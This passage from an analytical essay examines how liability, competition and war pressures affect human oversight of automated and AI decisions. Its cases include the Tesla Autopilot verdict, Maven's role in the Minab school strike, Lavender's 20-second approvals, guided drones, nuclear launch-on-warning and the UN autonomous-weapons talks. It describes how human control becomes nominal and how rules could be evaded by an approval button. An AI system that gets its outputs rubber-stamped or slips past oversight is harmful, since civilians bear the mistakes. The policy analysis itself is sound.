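Liability alone would probably not have made airlines keep the extra pilot. Suppose a relief pilot costs an airline $300 an hour, or $3,600 on a 12-hour flight, and a crash would cost it $1 billion. By the break-even rule, the pilot is worth paying for only if removing them would cause more than one extra crash in about 280,000 flights. Airliners have a fatal accident only once in several million flights. An airline could therefore save money by accepting a large increase in risk, unless it also expected a crash to drive away customers. EASA applied a stricter test, requiring those who wanted the change to show that the new arrangement was as safe as the old one.

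The rule also removes most of the competitive pressure. No European airline can undercut another by flying with one pilot at the controls, and a foreign airline that did so could fly only to countries that accepted the practice. The critics could fairly reply that manufacturers have a good reason to keep improving cockpits, which may one day pass EASA's test.

### Making the decider pay

Even where no licence requires a person, liability can give a company a reason to involve one, because the company may have to pay for more of the harm it causes.

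In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury valued the harm at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, making its share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

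Tesla would have borne a third of the loss, but punitive damages raised what it owed to nearly twice the whole loss. The verdict doesn't particularly encourage companies to consult humans, because the driver was already supposed to be supervising and Tesla could have reduced the danger with a standing limit that kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for.

A human supervisor can also protect a company from liability. The jury assigned the Tesla driver two thirds of the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the person in the driver's seat later pleaded guilty to endangerment. When a Waymo with an empty driver's seat causes a crash, no driver can share the blame. A company may therefore have a legal reason to keep a supervisor who can do little to prevent accidents, the arrangement Green warns against.

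The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make software companies easier to sue. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise after sale through updates or the system's own learning.

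Insurance can strengthen these incentives if insurers charge less to companies with better controls. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general business policies, and W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion. Insurers can cope with one large loss, but they fear that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. A company without cover has more reason to be careful if it could pay the damages itself. If it couldn't, the exclusion mostly shifts the loss to the victims.

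Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $50,000. A human review that halved the risk would save society $500,000 a year but save the company just $25,000. If the review cost $200,000 a year, the company would skip it. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but only if an insurer were willing to sell it. Hardly any company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people or disabled a country's power grid, and money could not undo much of the damage.

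Liability also works poorly when victims can't trace the harm to its cause. A driverless car records its sensor data and actions, whereas a patient whose health declines months after an insurer refuses treatment may never establish why. The new directive covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so a person who loses only money because an AI system wrongly refused a loan can't claim under it.

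Liability, even when it works perfectly, rewards a company for having fewer accidents, however it achieves this. Waymo has good reason to keep its remote agents while their advice prevents crashes. If the agents began to cause more errors like the one with the school bus than they prevented, the same threat of damages would push the company to stop asking them. If Waymo's safety figures are right, liability already discourages the use of human drivers, because a taxi company that put people back behind the wheel would injure more passengers and pay more in damages. Legislators could still require a human driver, as aviation rules require a second pilot, but they would have to justify the extra injuries.

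## Military targeting and drones: human approval in wartime

Critics of incremental delegation expect competitive pressure to be strongest in war. Courts and aviation agencies can punish a company for removing a person from a decision, or forbid the change, but two armies at war have no such authority above them.

### From finding a target to striking it

The American armed forces divide targeting into six phases. *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of a strike that hit an Iranian school in February 2026, describes the phases and the checks that doctrine requires.

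| Phase | What people decide |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets what the strikes should achieve |
| 2. Target development | Analysts confirm that each site is a lawful military target and that the information about it is current |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them |
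| 5. Planning and execution | Crews plan the mission and carry it out |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again |

Military lawyers at each level of command also check that the proposed targets are lawful.

Commanders who say that a human decides usually mean the approval in phase four. But nobody can personally inspect hundreds of sites, so that approval depends on the analysts' work in phase two. If the file lists a school as a naval base, that is what the lawyer and the commander will read.

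### The case for machine speed

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, applies the critics' claim to combat, which it describes as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. According to the article, AI can shorten the first two steps almost to nothing, but the loop still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An enemy that let machines complete the whole loop would act many times faster. Amdahl's law implies a similar limit on the speed of AI research.

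The article limits this argument to decisions in which attackers and defenders are racing each other, and its clearest examples come from computer networks. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack exploiting it fell to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. At that speed, a defender who takes a week to approve a repair will often be too late.

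Some decisions in physical combat also leave little time for human approval. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 10 kilometres in 33 seconds, so warships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically while the crew supervises. A naval base doesn't move, so an army that spends another hour checking it loses very little, unless its leaders want a huge number of strikes at once.

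In the two-firm example, a law ended the prisoner's dilemma by making each firm bear more of the harm. But enemies at war can't sue each other, and governments have only begun to negotiate international rules for autonomous weapons. Most of the harm from a mistaken strike falls on civilians on the other side. Under the break-even rule, an army that bears almost none of that harm has little reason of its own to check targets carefully.

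### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said the operation was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

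The main software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

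According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some years before the war an American army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If analysts gave each of the first day's 1,000 targets a fresh half-hour check, a staff of 2,000 could finish in 15 minutes, while a staff of 20 would need 25 hours. CENTCOM may well have had far more than 20 people on the task, but an army that keeps only enough staff to run its software won't have enough to check the software's work.

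Cooper said in a video on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In April he told reporters that humans are "always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). Both remarks concern who had the authority to decide, and would be true whether officers examined each target for an hour or for ten seconds.

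The Pentagon had cut the staff who looked for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. These cuts came before the war, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority, so Iran's speed did not force them.

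### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to 168.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, and the school later added a sports field and brightly painted walls, which were visible in commercial satellite images. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Just Security reports that CENTCOM officers used that listing to draw up the coordinates without checking it against current images. The failure therefore probably occurred in phase two, before the commander's approval.

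Early accounts played down AI's role in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. Officials thought an AI error was unlikely, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* concluded from press reports that human error was the key factor. It also found it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude, which the military reportedly used with Maven, was the main cause.

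Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to Maven. Its investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site, partly because of the staff cuts. Officials also told Bloomberg that President Trump's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to compile targets. CNN reported in July that intelligence systems had displayed warnings that the information was out of date, and that users had ignored them, much as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails.

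Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both Palantir's statement and Bloomberg's account could be true, because Maven can't correct the military's official intelligence databases and could have passed on a wrong label while working as designed. Such mistakes can also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. Just Security suggests that software may make an old error more convincing by making it falsely appear to be the result of analysis.

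David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed in June, but said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If they are right, a person was consulted about the strike, but the consultation failed. The approval was nominal if nobody involved had looked at a recent picture of the building.

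The need for speed doesn't explain this failure well, because the school wasn't moving and a day's delay wouldn't have let Iran do anything there. If most of the first day's targets came from plans made in advance, checking each one for half an hour would have taken about 500 hours, which the nine people missing from CENTCOM's civilian-harm team could have completed in about a week before the war. The haste seems to have come from American leaders, who wanted a very large first strike.

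The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March. The military also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. The findings were still secret on 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

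The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM has also strengthened its reviews of planned targets before commanders authorise strikes. These changes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations add controls after accidents. But much of the new checking is automatic, and outsiders can't judge the rest without the inquiry's findings.

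The US has no rule that stops or slows a campaign after a disaster of this kind. The commentary on Maven proposes a rule under which grave civilian harm would trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. Stock exchanges have had similar halts since the Flash Crash. But a trading halt applies to every trader, while an army that paused alone would give its enemy time to recover.

Individual officers could still face punishment. Just Security argues that a war crime generally requires intent, which an outdated database entry doesn't show, although the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. American military law also punishes neglect of duty, even if no one meant to hit a school. Prosecutors would have to show who had the duty to check the listing, which is hard when each office relied on the one before it.

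### Lavender and the 20-second check

Reports on the war in Gaza describe hurried approval in more detail. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it listed as many as 37,000 men.

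The officers said that the army had checked a sample of the names, found about 90% of them correct and then let staff rely on the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake but couldn't distinguish a fighter from a police officer, a relative or someone with the same name. At that pace, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in 206 hours. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong.

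The Israeli military disputes this, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and may not have seen how other units worked. But a rule requiring independent examination is weak evidence that analysts did it, as Cigna's records of its doctors' reviews suggest. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would be better evidence than either side's statements.

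Hamas had no comparable system for choosing targets, so Israel wasn't racing against a faster decision-maker. There was probably no such race in Iran either. The Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier wars in Gaza, and the officers said their own commanders pressed them to produce more. This weakens the critics' explanation but not their prediction, because an army that wants more strikes can reduce human approval to a formality even if its enemy is slow.

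### Drones that lose contact

Operators in Ukraine steer small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera, and both armies jam the radio link. The signal tends to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and the ground blocks the signal. The drone must then finish the attack without the operator or miss.

Terminal guidance software lets a drone finish its attack after it loses the link to its operator. The operator flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen, and the software follows the marked object until impact. A human is still consulted, because a person chooses the target before the attack. But once the link fails, the operator can no longer supervise the attack or call the drone off if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

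In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Such estimates may be too high, since the technology's makers and keenest users have the most data, but armies would find even half that gain very hard to turn down.

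In 2025, most of Ukraine's small attack drones probably still needed a pilot all the way to the target. The drone software company Auterion announced that July that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the about 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Other companies sold similar equipment, so the true share of drones with such guidance was higher.

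Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that unroll a thin optical cable behind them. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers can't affect it. It adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but within those limits the operator can still decide whether to strike and can abort. Here competition has produced a weapon that keeps a person in control, because a person who can see the target is still useful.

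A drone that searched an area and chose its own target would be a much bigger step. Bondar describes removing soldiers from direct combat as Ukraine's long-term aim, but found that AI mostly supported people's decisions in the systems in use at the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. Any weapon that reliably hits the targets people select will hit a wrongly selected target just as reliably.

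### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way, and it doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

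A commander can exercise judgement before an attack by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what kinds of target. The weapon may then attack without further human approval. How much protection these standing limits give depends on how tightly the commander sets them. A weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea for an hour is far less dangerous than one that attacks vehicles near a town for a week.

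The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials before the military develops an autonomous weapon and again before it puts one into use. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person are exempt, as are some supervised defences, such as a ship's automatic guns. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, so the safeguard could weaken in wartime even if the directive doesn't change.

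The 2012 version was fairly strict about jamming. A semi-autonomous drone that lost contact with its operator could continue towards a target the operator had already selected, but it could not pick a new one. Terminal guidance of the kind used in Ukraine would meet that rule, but a drone that went on to search for another target would first need Pentagon review as an autonomous weapon.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Two officials could honestly disagree about whether a guided drone counts as one, and therefore about whether it needs the senior review.

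On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is intended to help the Pentagon buy and use such weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would unite the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

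The approved mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying expensive equipment with inexpensive drones. Using so many drones also adds pressure to consult humans less. If each operator can control only one drone at a time, flying 10,000 at once takes 10,000 operators. If each operator gives orders to 50, the military needs only 200, but no operator can watch every attack by their drones. Directive 3000.09 is unchanged and applies to the new command as it does to the rest of the Pentagon.

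### Can a supplier insist on human decisions?

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a stricter rule through its existing contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million. It accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth had ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which ruled out both exceptions.

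Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. In a statement on 26 February, he called today's leading AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them, but said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and offered to help make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a company couldn't dictate how the military made decisions.

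The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation that can shut a firm out of defence work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists OpenAI among the companies recruited to replace Anthropic. The war began the day after Trump's order, when Claude was reportedly still in use.

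Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the government's measures, finding that they probably punished the company for its speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned how far the government can go in punishing a supplier that tries to set such terms, and neither settled whether a supplier may set them. The government can buy from someone else either way.

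OpenAI says its models must not direct autonomous weapons, but its published contract language applies this ban only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the contract language adds little to the directive's limits. OpenAI also says it provides its models only through the cloud, not on the weapon itself. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, so this technical limit probably restricts the military more than the contract's wording does.

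The episode supports the critics' view of competition between suppliers. A company that insisted on a human decision lost business, and a rival with looser terms was ready to take its place. If every capable supplier had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the condition, build its own model or force a company to comply. A joint refusal is conceivable because there are only a few leading developers, but it might raise the same antitrust questions as an agreement to slow research.

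Anthropic's condition also would not have protected the children in Minab, because it concerned weapons that act without a person, and Maven recommended targets to people who then approved them. To prevent people from approving targets without properly reviewing them, a supplier would have to demand something like a minimum standard of review, and it would need access to classified records to know whether the military was meeting it.

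### What unchecked speed costs

The article in The Cipher Brief criticizes armies for keeping people in the loop who can't verify what they approve, though it doesn't recommend full autonomy for lethal weapons. A person given a list of targets during a fast operation can spot an absurd one but can't redo the analysis behind the others, so the approval step takes time and adds little safety. The article suggests either slowing the system until people can properly review the targets, or admitting that the machine decides and designing controls for that.

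Narrowing the system's task is probably the better choice for most strikes, because fixed targets leave time for a proper check. The article's objection is much stronger for missile defence, where a person cannot deliberate fast enough to be useful. But even there, acting quickly has led to friendly fire. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries, which can identify and engage incoming missiles largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Tornado's crew died because the system misclassified their aircraft as a missile and the operators accepted the classification.

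Friendly fire gives an army a stronger reason to consult people before an attack than civilian deaths do, because the army bears the whole loss. If 1% of a drone's attacks hit its own side, soldiers will refuse to work near it, however fast it is. The same drone could hit civilians far from its own troops at the same rate without making any soldier unwilling to work near it. So armies may keep careful human checks where their own forces are close by and let those checks weaken elsewhere.

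Escalation harms both sides. In a 2020 study by RAND, an American research organisation, experts played out a crisis in which both sides had autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. One game can't establish how real governments would behave. But the mechanism resembles the Flash Crash, except that no one can pause two navies the way the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds.

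Commanders also have reasons to want control. They may hold fire to allow a negotiation, to protect an informant or because a target has become less important, and a machine acting on the previous day's orders would not have this information. Cooper's repeated assurances about human decisions suggest that military leaders still see political value in saying that a person decided. That gives them a reason to keep an approval step, but not necessarily to make it thorough.

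### Did faster targeting bring victory?

Fast targeting helped the United States destroy Iranian weapons. Arms Control Association reports that officers valued Maven for letting them strike so continuously that Iran could not rebuild. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that by 10 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and missile attacks by 90% since the start of the war. Destroyed launchers are the obvious explanation, although Iran may also have been running low on missiles or saving them.

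Faster targeting did not bring victory. On 11 March, with 5,500 targets hit, Trump said that there was "practically nothing left to target" and that the operation might end soon. American forces then carried out thousands more strikes, and in July Zhang still described CENTCOM as the command overseeing the war. Israel's war in Gaza lasted two years despite its much faster production of targets. Once the most valuable targets are gone, choosing the next ones faster mostly means hitting less important ones, and the other government still decides what it will accept, however many strikes are carried out.

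Neither war is a good test of the claim, because the side with AI targeting was already far stronger. The war in Ukraine is a better test, because Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones within months. By February 2026, after four years of fighting, neither had gained a lasting advantage from better guidance software. This is the expected result of a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides also now have less control over what their weapons hit.

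## Agreements between states to keep people in weapons decisions

Nuclear-armed states have kept people in the decision to launch, despite intense rivalry and the fact that a leader may have only minutes to choose. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and officers need some of that time to detect the launch, confirm it and reach the president.

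### The pressure to launch on warning

The United States and Russia each know where the other keeps its missile silos. A leader who waits for the first explosions could lose most of the missiles in those silos, so both countries have prepared to launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. A computer could give the order to fire within seconds of an alarm. In 2019 the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the website War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should develop an automated response based on AI.

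The main objection to launching automatically is that some alarms are false. In November 1979 a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced reports of incoming missiles. Officers compared the alarms with data from radars and satellites and found no attack. If a country launched automatically and its warning system produced one convincing false alarm every 20 years, it could expect to start a nuclear war by accident within about 20 years.

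The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had no power to launch anything, but he had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

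Petrov said the computer rated its warning as highly reliable, so software that consulted people only about low-rated warnings would not have consulted him. He caught the error because he knew something about how a war would start that nobody had programmed into the system. The incident is a good argument for consulting a person before every launch, however reliable the software rates the warning. It doesn't prove that Petrov alone prevented a war, because the commanders above him might also have doubted a five-missile attack.

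### What Perimeter left to people

The Soviet Union went a long way towards automating retaliation. From 1985 it operated Perimeter, a system that could order a nuclear counterattack even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described a system that still needed people:

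1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military high command still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to go ahead, they fired command rockets, which flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

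In the Soviet Perimeter system, people made the decisions at the beginning and near the end, but software determined when the officers in the bunker gained the power to approve a launch. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without those officers and rejected it. Still, the officers would have had little information and nobody to ask, so their approval might have been nominal. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders don't know how the current version works or which decisions people make in it.

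Yarynich also thought Perimeter made it safer to wait. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and hold fire, confident that Soviet forces would retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. If Yarynich was right, automating part of the retaliation gave people more time to judge the warning.

### What governments have promised

| Commitment | What it promises | Who can check it |
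| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | People will control and take part in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons | No outside body |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control | No outside body |
| US defence policy law for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions | Congress, through hearings and budgets |

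The 2022 promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, because it covers the information that reaches a leader. Under the 2024 wording, a president could make the decision personally but rely entirely on an AI system's report that an attack had begun. A president with six minutes to decide and no time to question the report would be in much the same position as a commander who approves a wrongly labelled target.

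The American law sets out a policy but no penalties. In 2023, Senator Markey and other members of Congress had introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It did not pass in that Congress.

Russia joined neither of the joint statements. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand while trading threats with Donald Trump. Later that year, the United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Voting no doesn't withdraw an earlier promise, but it suggests little interest in turning the promises into shared rules. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, which gives it less reason to hurry a launch decision. But the Pentagon says China is building the ability to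 launch on warning.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors counted missiles and warheads but never examined who or what could order a launch, so the treaty's expiry removed little assurance about human control.

### Why restraint may hold without inspectors

A leader who launches on a false alarm invites retaliation that destroys their own country. Suppose the harm to the state from that mistake is 100. If the warning is real and the state waits, it loses the missiles in its silos. If it has no other way to retaliate, suppose the harm from that loss is also 100. Launching is then the better choice once the warning is more than 50% likely to be real. But if the state also has submarines that will survive the attack, the harm from waiting might be only 5, and it should launch only if the warning is more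 than 95% likely to be real, a level of confidence that few warnings could justify within minutes.

In the assurance game, each side keeps consulting people as long as it expects the other to do so. A state with hidden submarines depends less on that expectation. It has reason to keep people in the decision even if its rival automates, because its own false alarms would be just as dangerous. A state whose whole force is vulnerable is closer to the assurance game, since it can risk waiting only if it believes the other side won't strike first. Inspections would be much more useful to such a state.

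Few other decisions have these features. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually saves money, and an army that hits the wrong building abroad suffers little of the damage. A drone operator who waits may lose the target for good. Nuclear launch decisions are also so rare that keeping people available for them costs little, while an army striking 1,000 targets a day can save a lot of staff time by shortening each check.

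Restraint could weaken if better sensors and AI made submarines easy to find, because waiting would become more dangerous and leaders would want faster decisions. Only a handful of serious false alarms are on record, so decades without an accidental launch are limited evidence that the arrangement is safe.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have made much less progress on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, the treaty's members agreed to hold further discussions and develop rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted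 binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

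The American government wanted five more years of expert work on a nonbinding document. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its reasons. Governments can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changes, and such rules avoid creating one law for countries that ratify a treaty and another for the rest. The United States also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, so new restrictions might lead to more deaths.

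The argument about speed is somewhat persuasive, given how long the talks have taken. But a nonbinding rule gives a state little reason to trust that its enemy will obey, and the argument about civilians relies on states' own accounts of how they use these weapons. The United States has also hardened its position, voting for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against one in 2025.

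Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, it agreed that human control helps ensure that weapons comply with the laws of war, but said each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. A state could then count almost any arrangement as human control, including a glance at a screen. The transcript, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, also shows that China was more cautious and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria replied to calls for further talks that another round would settle nothing, and Panama suggested cutting any such talks to five days.

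Two older agreements suggest that a ban might work when armies have little need for the weapon. In 1995 members of the same convention banned blinding lasers without providing for inspections, and armies have largely complied, probably because such lasers offered them little that other weapons didn't. Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, are cheap and useful to a defender. When the convention's members could not agree to ban them, other governments negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because of the Russian threat.

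The News International reports that some observers want states to consider a separate process for autonomous weapons too, which would avoid the consensus rule. But autonomous drones are far more useful than blinding lasers, and a country whose rival hasn't joined the treaty might leave it, as Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty.

### Rules about limits, not approval

Even a binding agreement might not require a person to approve each attack. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft for the talks by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself.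 These are mostly standing limits rather than requirements to consult a person. The closest provision to a consultation requirement is that a system should not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

Several governments resisted anything stricter when the experts met in late August and early September 2026. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It said that threats in air defence arrive within seconds, so nobody could intervene meaningfully. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it.

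Singapore's objection is strong for missile defence but much weaker for a drone that spends an hour searching for vehicles, because an operator with a working link would have time to answer.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took a middle position at the same meeting. It said the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but that people must control its effects in each attack. It wanted the limits to be compulsory. Bangladesh similarly warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

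To prevent nominal approval, a 2024 draft had also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. The British disarmament group Article 36 welcomed that phrase in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), but the December 2025 draft does not contain it. A state might therefore escape the rules by adding an approval button, if pressing the button counts as intervention. In a statement to the talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024), a training and research foundation, had urged states to spell out what human control requires, because otherwise they might resort to "nominal human control".

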